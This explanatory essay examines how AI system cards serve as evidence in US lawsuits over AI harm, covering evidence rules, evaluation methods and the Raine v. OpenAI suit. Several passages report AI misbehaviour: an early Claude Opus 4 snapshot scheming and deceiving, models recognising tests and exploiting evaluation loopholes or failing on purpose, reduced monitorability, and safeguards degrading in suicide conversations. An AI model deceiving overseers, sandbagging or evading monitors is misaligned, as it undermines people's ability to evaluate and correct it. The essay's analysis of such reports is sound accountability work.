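# System cards as evidence in disputes over AI harm

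## What a system card is and how a court uses a company's own document

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes about one of its models or products, usually on the day of release. It describes the tests the developer ran, the dangers it found and the safeguards it added. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish system cards for their major models. They wrote the early ones mainly for researchers, customers and policymakers, but lawyers now read them too. Bereaved families, authors who object to the use of their books as training data, campaign groups and state attorneys general quote the cards against the companies that wrote them, and the companies quote them in their own defence. How much a quotation can prove depends on what kind of document a card is and how American courts treat a company's own statements.

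### From the model card to the system card

The system card began with the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues, presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed a standard document to accompany any trained model. A later review, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), lists its nine sections: basic facts about the model, intended uses, factors that might change its performance (such as which group of people it is applied to), performance measures, test data, training data, numerical results, ethical questions, and caveats and advice. The card was meant to let prospective users compare models on accuracy and, through separate results for different groups of people, on fairness. Mitchell and colleagues also hoped it would help regulators work out what to ask. The 2024 review reports a concern that the format serves engineers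 and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs, some of whom are now plaintiffs.

A model card describes only a model. In February 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, introduced system cards to explain how several models and other software work together in one product. An early example covered how Instagram ranks posts in its feed. Meta's engineers pointed out that the same image classifier might flag harmful content in one system and help recommend posts in another, so a description of the classifier alone explains little about either system. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, similarly distinguishes model cards, which cover a model's performance and context, from system cards, which cover how a whole system performs a task. The distinction matters in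 a lawsuit because the injured person used a whole product, including its filters and interface, rather than the model alone.

Developers use these names inconsistently. Samadi observes in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (2026) that Google DeepMind often gives the title "model card" to documents that contain a good deal of system-level safety information. Anthropic changed "model card" to "system card" on page 13 of its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) shortly after publishing it, but four days later referred to "the Opus 4.5 model card" in the same change log that recorded the correction. A document's contents determine what it is, whatever its title. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes a system card as "a detailed report" of its safety work before release.

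The developer also decides how much to include. NTIA found that many companies had begun to release cards voluntarily and that the results varied widely. Meta gave a percentage for each source of LLaMA's training data, but for LLaMA 2 it mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to give the size, hardware or training method of GPT-4. NTIA said such differences make it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". California has since required the largest developers to publish some of this material, but no outsider has to check a card before it is published. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a newsletter article from a group called The AI Research Center, notes that a card is the developer's own account, which can disclose the basis of a decision to release without proving that the decision was right.

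### The parts of one card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a fair specimen. The company published it on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. (It is already not the newest; OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.)

The Astra system card opens with a seven-point summary that includes some unflattering findings. OpenAI reports that Astra resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training, better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is its first widely released model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each level requires. OpenAI concedes that Astra has become harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers.

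The card then briefly describes the training data, mentioning little more than "diverse datasets" and some filtering, and explains how OpenAI used the model internally. Most of the rest is test results on harmful requests, users under 18, jailbreaks, health questions, factual errors, and alignment, meaning whether the model stays within what its users and developer intend. The assessment of dangerous capabilities starts seventy pages into the PDF version. Most of the tests are OpenAI's own. The UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran a few, and OpenAI presents their findings in the card.

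Interpreting the scores requires knowing how OpenAI produced them. It built one set, the "Production Benchmarks", around conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and ran the model without the product's system-level safeguards. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. Another set covers conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI used a fixed list of hostile prompts and a multi-turn test in which the attacker adjusts after reading each answer. The model passes the multi-turn test only if it withstands every attempt.

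Elsewhere the company averages over single queries, which is a different measure. Astra scored 99.79%, up from 96.23%, against indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in outside material try to redirect the model. If each query were independent, a model with a 99.79% success rate would get through 1,000 queries without a failure only about 12% of the time (0.9979 to the power of 1,000). A lawyer for either side could therefore quote an accurate number from a card and still give a jury the wrong impression.

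The card is also a web page that OpenAI keeps editing. On 9 September the company added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. On 22 September it corrected Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the earlier tests. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, one of a long series of system card reviews, that many things "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong".

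### From complaint to verdict

A US civil case starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what happened and why the law provides a remedy. A system card passage that appears in the complaint is part of an allegation. The company will usually ask the judge to dismiss the case, through a motion to dismiss in federal court or a demurrer in a California state court. At this pleading stage, the judge makes no findings of fact, but assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then provide a remedy. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), federal judges also require the alleged facts to make the claim plausible, and they disregard bare conclusions such as "the defendant was negligent". If the motion fails, the judge has ruled only that the plaintiff may try to prove the allegations, so a headline saying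 the judge "ruled that the company knew" is almost certainly wrong.

Companies often want the judge to read the whole card at this point, including its caveats. A federal judge may consider the card if the complaint relies heavily on it. But in *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018), the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states warned judges against using such documents to settle factual disputes in the defendant's favour, so a well-drafted caveat will seldom end a case early.

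If the claim survives, the case moves to discovery, when each side can compel the other to hand over internal documents. A system card may help a plaintiff most at this stage. A lawyer who has seen a published table of self-harm scores knows to request the test conversations, the grading instructions, earlier runs with worse results, and the messages in which staff discussed the release date. Without the card, the lawyer would have to guess what exists.

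After discovery, either side may seek summary judgment. The judge then looks at evidence rather than allegations and decides whether any real dispute about an important fact remains for trial. At a jury trial, the judge decides whether a document is admissible, meaning whether the jury may see it. The jury decides its weight, meaning how far to believe it and what to conclude from it, so it may find an admitted system card unpersuasive. Most civil cases settle before trial, so few juries will ever weigh a system card.

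### Admissibility

Relevance is a low bar. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 401, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, and section 210 of California's Evidence Code is to the same effect. With system cards the trouble lies in the match between the document and the product. A card for one model may have little bearing on an injury that involved another, and OpenAI itself warns against direct comparison with scores in its earlier cards, since its policies, graders and datasets change. Even a single card can cover more than one product. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes one model in two configurations with different levels of safeguards, so a result for one need not hold for the other. (Where the card postdates the injury, a separate rule on subsequent remedial measures, meaning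 safety improvements made afterwards, may also come into play.)

The party offering a system card must next authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they say it is (Federal Rule 901; California section 1400). Showing that a card on OpenAI's website came from OpenAI should not be difficult. Proving what the card said on a particular date may be harder, because companies can edit their cards, so a party who relies on one needs a copy from the date that matters. On 10 February 2026, for example, Anthropic edited a commitment in the Opus 4.6 card that had covered "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it covered "all future frontier models" above that threshold. Anthropic explained that it was restoring the wording of the original promise, which may well be true, but the added word narrowed the card's text.

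The hearsay rule does not stop a party from using a system card against the company that published it under its own name, though hearsay would seem the most likely objection. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. That reason has little force when the statement is the company's own, so Federal Rule 801(d)(2) does not count an opposing party's own statement as hearsay. California reaches the same result through exceptions to its hearsay rule. Section 1220 covers a party's own statements, and section 1222 covers statements by someone the party authorised to speak for it on the subject.

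The rules for internal messages are more complicated, and they differ between federal and California courts. The federal rule covers any employee's statement about a matter within the scope of their job, if they made it while they still held that job. California has no equivalent general rule. Its courts ask whether the employee had authority to speak for the company, which is easier to show for a senior executive than for a junior engineer. An engineer's worried message about a test could therefore be easier to admit in federal court than in a California state court, at least as proof that the worry was correct.

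The message raises no hearsay problem in either system when it is offered to prove that the company had the worry. A plaintiff who wants to establish notice, meaning that the company knew or should have known of a risk at a given date, relies on the fact that somebody at the company made or received the statement, not on whether it was true. The same reasoning applies to a system card.

A company cannot use the party-opponent rule to introduce its own system card. If OpenAI wants to prove to a jury that Astra scored 99.79%, it needs a witness who can testify about the tests, or a hearsay exception such as the one for routine business records. When one side introduces part of a document, however, the other may introduce whatever further part fairness requires (Federal Rule 106; California section 356 is similar), so the jury will usually hear the card's caveats along with the damaging sentence.

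When a system card includes an outside evaluator's findings, it contains one organisation's statements inside another's. A plaintiff who wants to use Apollo Research's results against OpenAI has to show that OpenAI adopted them as its own, or find another legal basis for using them. A developer has probably adopted a finding if it prints the finding and bases its safety argument on it, but adoption is arguable if it prints a rebuttal alongside.

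Finally, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its value as proof (Federal Rule 403; California section 352). OpenAI's Production Benchmarks would be an obvious target for this objection. If a model failed one in ten of the self-harm conversations in such a set, jurors might mistake that for the failure rate among ordinary users, even though the company had picked the conversations for their difficulty. But the word "substantially" makes the rule favor admission, and a judge would more likely admit the figure and let the company's experts explain it.

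### Two meanings of "admission"

Lawyers still call a statement admitted under the party-opponent rule a "party admission," even if it confesses nothing. The statement is evidence, and the party may contest it. For example, an opponent could show a jury OpenAI's statement that Astra's monitorability has decreased. OpenAI could then call a researcher to testify that the finding came largely from tests in which staff had instructed the model to evade the monitors, and the jury would weigh both.

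A judicial admission is a concession made within the lawsuit, and it settles the point. If a complaint alleges that OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and the company's formal answer reads "admitted", nobody has to prove the date, and OpenAI cannot argue for a different one unless the judge lets it withdraw the concession. A published document is never a judicial admission. Press reports that a company "admitted" in a system card that its product was defective are wrong on two counts, because the card is not a judicial admission and reporting a failed test does not concede a defect in the legal sense.

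### What each claim requires

The plaintiff normally has to show that each element of a claim is more likely true than not. The details vary by state.

To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to do what a reasonable company would have done (the standard of care), and caused actual harm through that failure. Courts can consider industry custom and the company's own policies when deciding what the standard requires, but they are not bound by either.

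A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes it unreasonably dangerous, and the maker may be liable even if it took care. In California, a plaintiff can succeed by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the maker can avoid liability by proving that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the plaintiff to identify a feasible safer design. Whether a chatbot counts as a "product" is in dispute.

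Under the failure-to-warn doctrine, a company is liable for not telling users about a risk it knew or should have known about. The plaintiff must also show that the missing warning caused the injury, typically by arguing that a proper warning would have changed what somebody did.

Deception requires a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable people about something important to them. It includes half-truths, which are literally accurate but mislead because of what they leave out. A private plaintiff generally has to show that they relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result, but many consumer protection statutes don't require this of a state attorney general.

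### Six questions for every case

A sentence from a system card can be good evidence on one of these elements and useless on another, so it helps to ask separately what the card shows about each of the following.

1. **Did the developer run a test?** A card is usually good evidence of this, for the model version and the conditions it describes.
2. **Did the developer know of a risk at a particular date?** The publication date gives the latest point at which it can have learned what it published. Whether it knew earlier, and how much earlier, is a matter for internal records.
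3. **Was care lacking?** Somebody has to establish what a reasonable developer would have done with the same result, which normally means expert testimony.
4. **Was the product defective?** A failure in a model without its safeguards may or may not carry over to the product that people used.
5. **Did the defect cause this injury?** Test scores concern models in general. The plaintiff needs the actual conversations, and often medical evidence or the testimony of people who knew the user.
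6. **Did the developer mislead the public?** Here the card may itself be the wrongful statement, and the proof lies in comparing it with what the company knew when it published.

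## How system cards changed from 2022 to 2026

In April 2022, two months after Meta introduced the term, OpenAI published a system card for its image generator, DALL·E 2. The documents then grew quickly. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, by Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, counts one page in OpenAI's model card for GPT-3 (2020) and 60 in its system card for GPT-4 (2023). Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) has 319 pages. Developers also keep changing the headings, tests and scoring, which makes it harder for a lawyer to compare an old card with a new one to show that a product became more dangerous or that a company tested it less.

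### Six cards side by side

| Model | Card published | Length | Severe risks assessed | Other prominent subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 60 pages | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication | False statements, harmful content, bias, economic effects |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | About 40 pages | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication | Capabilities, bias, elections |
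| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | About 120 pages | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; autonomy | Alignment, cheating on tasks, model welfare |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 60 pages | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Flattery of users, deception, false statements, health |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | At least 210 pages | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | Alignment, mental health, AI agents, model welfare |
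| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | More than 70 pages | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Users under 18, alignment, monitorability |

("Model welfare" is the question of whether the model itself has interests that deserve moral weight.)

The GPT-4 card covered a wide range of social harms. As Samadi recounts, OpenAI cautioned that the card's examples were selective and many of its evaluations were incomplete. More than fifty experts took part in the adversarial testing. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not in the setting the center used.

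Later cards follow the companies' safety frameworks more closely. In the GPT-4o card (2024), OpenAI rated the model low or medium on cybersecurity, biological threats, persuasion and autonomy. Under its framework at the time, a "high" rating after safeguards would have blocked release. Anthropic used one card for two models it released under different levels of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3. Such cards largely explain why the company's own rules allowed the release, which helps a plaintiff compare those rules with what the company did.

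Both companies have published newer cards since September. OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rates both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, but rates only Astra High for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI also moved the assessment of dangerous capabilities from section 10 in the first Astra card to section 2 in the new one, by the numbering Mowshowitz follows in his review.

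Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the system card's account of training. However, the November card has a section on whether the model tends to publish harmful content to public package registries, the sites where programmers download shared code. The September card had no such heading.

Most of the outside testers in the recent cards are organisations. METR, which measures what AI systems can do unaided, tested Mythos 5.1's ability to carry out AI research. Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI models, helped test Astra against prompt injection, in addition to the work by the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. But Anthropic says it ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations itself.

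### Where the extra pages went

The cards have grown most in areas that few injured users will sue over. The Fable 5.1 card has 49 pages on alignment, 27 on model welfare, and about four on mental health evaluations, which cover suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. The first Astra card has about fifty pages on alignment and monitorability and less than one on simulated mental health conversations, though OpenAI reports other self-harm results elsewhere in it.

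Khuu and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the GPT-5 card by a different method. Two annotators listed every statement in the card about a capability or a threat that OpenAI had dealt with, and worked out what requirement each statement seemed meant to satisfy. A third expert helped settle disagreements. They identified 74 claims and 22 requirements, and 29 of the claims concerned a single requirement, on biological and chemical capability. But on emotional dependency and psychological distress, the annotators could extract only a promise of continuing research, with no measurable behaviour.

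The annotators reconstructed the requirements, and OpenAI never undertook to meet them in those words. The space a card gives a topic also doesn't show how much testing the company did, since a developer may run thousands of self-harm conversations and print one row of results. The imbalance between sections is more useful as a guide to discovery. A plaintiff can request the tests behind the short sections and find out whether the testing was limited too.

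### What the developers took out

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks. It said it would handle the risk by other means, including its rules on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Persuasion had been the highest-rated category in the GPT-4o card less than a year before. The lack of a persuasion rating in later cards shows only that OpenAI stopped publishing one under that framework, though a plaintiff who argues that a chatbot talked somebody into a harmful act will find it suggestive. An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI's researchers continued the tests, changed them or abandoned them.

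Developers also retire saturated tests, on which models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer separate a better model from a worse one. OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection evaluations, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", from the Astra card, saying that recent models had saturated them. It had introduced its Production Benchmarks for much the same reason. Retiring such tests is reasonable, since keeping them would make a card less informative. But it interrupts the series of results, so a lawyer who wants to follow one risk over three years may find three different tests.

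Material missing from one system card is sometimes in another. Khuu and colleagues count only five pages in the GPT-5.1 card and 27 in the GPT-5.2 card. OpenAI published the GPT-5.2 card as an addition to an existing card and explained that its approach to safety was largely the one it had described for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 (OpenAI, *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). Anyone who complains that the GPT-5.2 card omits a safeguard therefore has to read the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards too. If a plaintiff showed a jury only the shortest of the three, OpenAI could ask to add the others under the rule that lets a party complete a misleading extract.

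### Measuring disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic record of what developers disclose, and it covers more than their system cards. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth a point. The average score was 37 for ten companies in October 2023, 58 for 14 companies in May 2024, and 40.69 for the 13 companies in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5.

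Some of this rise and fall comes from changes in method. For the first edition, the researchers scored what companies had already made public. For the second, they asked the companies to submit reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the indicators, with more questions about how companies acquire data and how people use the models, and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. They also compiled the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. So the drop from 58 to 40.69 is between scores for different sets of companies on different questions. But some of the decline is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, and in 2025 it did not.

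The scores also go out of date quickly. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3 as the OpenAI model in the Index and Claude 4 as Anthropic's, although the Index appeared in December 2025, four months after GPT-5 was released.

An expert witness might cite the Index as evidence of industry custom, though it would support only a modest claim. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose some risk evaluations, but seldom in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, and that no company adequately reports how much its training data overlaps with its test questions. The total score is much less useful in an injury case. Only ten of the 100 indicators fall under the headings of risks and model mitigations. Others cover, for example, the water used in training or the company's organisational chart, so a developer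 could lose a dozen points with no change in the safety of its product.

Smaller developers publish safety information less consistently. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 60% listed uses the model was unsuitable for, the part of a model card most like a product warning.

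### Whether the tests support the conclusions

A company can disclose many results and still leave readers unable to judge the conclusion it drew from them. To address this, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for benchmark tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, how the test was built and scored, how the model's abilities were drawn out, the results, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation.

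To meet the standard, a developer would report the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the number of questions and runs, a margin of error and a sample question. It would also state in advance which results would count for or against a dangerous capability. If a detail is too sensitive to make public, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement. The standard covers only reporting, so a poor test could meet it if the developer described the test fully.

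*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts judged most of the tests independently, all three authors resolved the differences together, and the companies had a chance to object. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. These were among the more detailed reports of their time, so reports from the rest of the industry were probably worse.

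Seven of the 23 criteria in the comparison went unmet in all three reports. None contained a sample question or a full account of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and none specified what finding would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. A plaintiff's expert might reasonably argue that this last omission is more than a technicality, because an outsider cannot tell whether a score justified a release if the developer never states which score would have stopped it.

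The Gemini report shows how much a missing baseline can hide. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models, and a reader could see that it had improved. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (For one test the human scores came from a harder version, which makes the model look better than it should.)

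Reviewers were making the same complaint in 2026. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not reach its second threshold for chemical and biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed the answer. He rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up such research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. Mowshowitz is a single commentator, and he thinks Anthropic's judgements usually lead to good decisions, but he objects that the judgements are informal and the thresholds vague.

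Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card contains an example. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training could run online influence campaigns, and the score fell within the range for the company's Tier 2 threshold on harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but a cross-examiner would still ask whether the company would have discounted a reassuring score for the same reasons.

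Even a well-reported test may make a model look safer than it is. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. For a court, this makes a good score weaker evidence that a product was safe. It doesn't weaken a bad score in the same way, because failing a test on purpose would usually make a model look worse. The exception is a test of dangerous skills, where failing makes the model look harmless.

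STREAM has limits as a legal benchmark. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025, after the three reports that Reed and colleagues reviewed, so it cannot show what the companies should have known to include in those reports. It also deals with weapons, so someone would have to argue that its criteria apply to conversations about suicide, though most of them (including the model version, the safeguards and the number of runs) plainly could.

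### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It said that the release was "experimental" and that a card would come when the model was generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, and the fuller report that Reed and colleagues used is dated 27 June. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said the model would not get a separate system card because it was not a frontier model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card on 20 August. Between those dates, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but the results were not yet public.

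The practice continued into 2026, when OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, the more expensive version. Readers could easily assume that the card covered the whole GPT-5.4 family.

Google's and OpenAI's explanations depend on labels they apply themselves. An "experimental" model can injure a user as readily as a finished one, and a model that is behind the frontier in mathematics may still respond badly to a suicidal teenager. Publishing late broke no general American rule, however. Bengio and colleagues report that most risk management remained voluntary, although 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and some jurisdictions, including California, had begun to impose legal duties.

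The dates matter in a lawsuit. Somebody injured while using Grok 4 in July 2025 could not have been misled or warned by a card that xAI published in August. The card might still help to prove notice if xAI's internal records showed that the tests came before the injury. Hendrycks's statement also illustrates why a missing card is weak evidence that no tests were done. The larger question of what a court may infer from a company's silence arises again in the authors' suits over training data.

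### Why scores from different cards do not line up

Suppose an older and a newer model each fail 5% of hostile prompts, independently of each other. A tester collects only the prompts that the older model failed and gives them to both. The older model scores 0% and the newer one 95%, although they are equally safe. In practice, models tend to share weaknesses, so the gap would be smaller, but the test would still favor the newer model.

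OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts for Astra does not allow a fair comparison with older models. OpenAI had other AI models write prompts that would break earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected to score lower. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. This guards against the possibility that Astra had only learned to resist one attacker's methods, but it does not remove the bias against the older models. A plaintiff hurt by an older model should be wary of quoting its score from a newer card, and so should a company that wants to show how much it has improved.

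Changing how a test is marked can affect scores as much as changing its questions. The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can find faults in laboratory procedures. In the o3 report, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that when SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that o3 was no more capable in virology than o1.

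To compare two models fairly, a party needs results for both from the same questions, marked the same way and run under the same safeguards. A single card sometimes includes these results. Otherwise an expert may have to rerun the tests, if the company still has the older model and a court orders it to provide access.

### Which version did the person use?

The conversation behind a lawsuit took place on a particular day, with a particular version of a model, in a product with its own instructions and filters. The test described in the system card may have used a different version or setup.

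Developers test models during training. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it, and included Apollo's advice in the system card. The advice is good evidence that Anthropic knew such behaviour could appear during training. A plaintiff who wanted to use it as evidence about the product would need proof that the released version still behaved this way. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic states that its results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, which makes it easier to match results to the released model.

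Safeguards can also make the system that was tested differ from the one a person used. Anthropic ran some tests on Mythos 5.1, to measure the underlying model, and others on Fable 5.1, to reflect what the public would encounter, and it labels which model each test used. It also found that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its own website, where a standing set of safety instructions accompanies each conversation. Somebody who used the same model through another company's app may not have had those instructions. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) notes that most system cards focus on the model and leave out other parts of the system, such as access controls, rate limits, and data logging and retention. Logging and retention affect whether a record of the conversation still exists.

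Figure labels can also be wrong. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card in June 2026, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Anyone relying on a saved copy of the first version would have attributed those results to the wrong configuration.

Models also keep changing after release. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that the comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of them and may differ from those it published at launch. If a man was harmed in the first week after GPT-5.6 Sol came out, and his family's lawyer found a score for Sol in the September Astra card, that score might come from a version updated after the harm, perhaps to fix the fault at issue. The launch card would be closer in time, though OpenAI could have changed the model within that week as well.

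Developers can also add new subjects to an existing card. OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card on 22 September 2026, and another on 29 September about "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Such additions are another reason to cite a card by the date of the copy used.

The company's records are the best way to establish whether the model tested was the one the person used. A plaintiff can ask in discovery for the model identifier attached to each message, the instructions and filters in force at the time, and the identifier of the snapshot tested for each published score. If the identifiers and safeguards match, the score describes the model the person used, though only under test conditions. If they differ, the plaintiff's expert has to explain why the difference does not matter, and the company's expert will probably argue that it does.

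## Raine v. OpenAI: a later system card as evidence about an earlier model

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Over the following months he confided in it about his anxiety and then about suicide. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

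Adam had been using GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The test scores his parents rely on come from the system card for its successor, GPT-5, which OpenAI published on 7 August 2025, almost four months after he died. His parents have to show that the GPT-5 card proves something about GPT-4o and about what the company knew while Adam was alive.

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the family in October 2025, brings claims for design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The distinction matters because California's evidence rules treat the two theories differently. The complaint also brings a claim under California's unfair competition law, a wrongful death claim, and a survival claim for the losses Adam himself suffered.

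### Paragraphs 109 to 114

In paragraphs 109 to 111, the lawyers allege that the GPT-5 card "suggests for the first time" that OpenAI had scored GPT-4o with single-prompt tests, in which the model responds to one harmful request. GPT-4o scored 100% on those tests in the category "self-harm/instructions", but 73.5% on a multi-turn test in the same category. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o's safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts", although it had designed the model for long conversations, and that the company "actively concealed" the danger.

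Paragraphs 112 to 114 discuss OpenAI's blog post *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued. In it, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a model that points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, gives an answer the safeguards should have prevented. The lawyers treat the post as an admission that OpenAI knew about the flaw, kept GPT-4o on the market anyway, and disclosed it only because of the lawsuit.

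So the Raines need to show that GPT-4o was weaker in long conversations, that OpenAI had tested it almost only with single prompts, that OpenAI knew of the weakness, and that it hid what it knew. They would have to prove each of these separately at trial, and the GPT-5 card is much better evidence of the weakness than of the concealment.

### What the two tests measured

OpenAI had introduced the multi-turn test, its Production Benchmarks, a few weeks earlier, in the July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser. It said there that the older, standard set had become relatively saturated and that it planned to stop publishing those scores. The Raines' lawyers say the reason for the new test is that it better reflects how people use the product. Both reasons may be true, since OpenAI described the new conversations as representative of production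 data, meaning real use. But OpenAI's explanation is somewhat awkward for the company, because if the standard test had become too easy to distinguish recent models, a score of 100% on it was weak evidence that GPT-4o was safe.

The new conversations were harder as well as longer, because OpenAI built the set around cases its existing models were handling badly. GPT-4o was probably one of those models, since it was ChatGPT's default until GPT-5 replaced it. If so, GPT-4o's score is low partly because OpenAI picked conversations it had gotten wrong. The same selection effect makes Astra look better than older models on jailbreak prompts. The complaint attributes the whole fall from 100% to 73.5% to conversation length, but the two scores alone cannot support that.

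An expert could separate the two effects by giving GPT-4o only the last request from each conversation, and then the same request preceded by all the earlier messages. If the model refused the request alone but complied when it followed the earlier messages, those messages changed the response. Some last requests would make no sense alone ("what about the other one?"), so the expert would have to rewrite or drop them. The Raines would need discovery to get the conversations and a working copy of the model.

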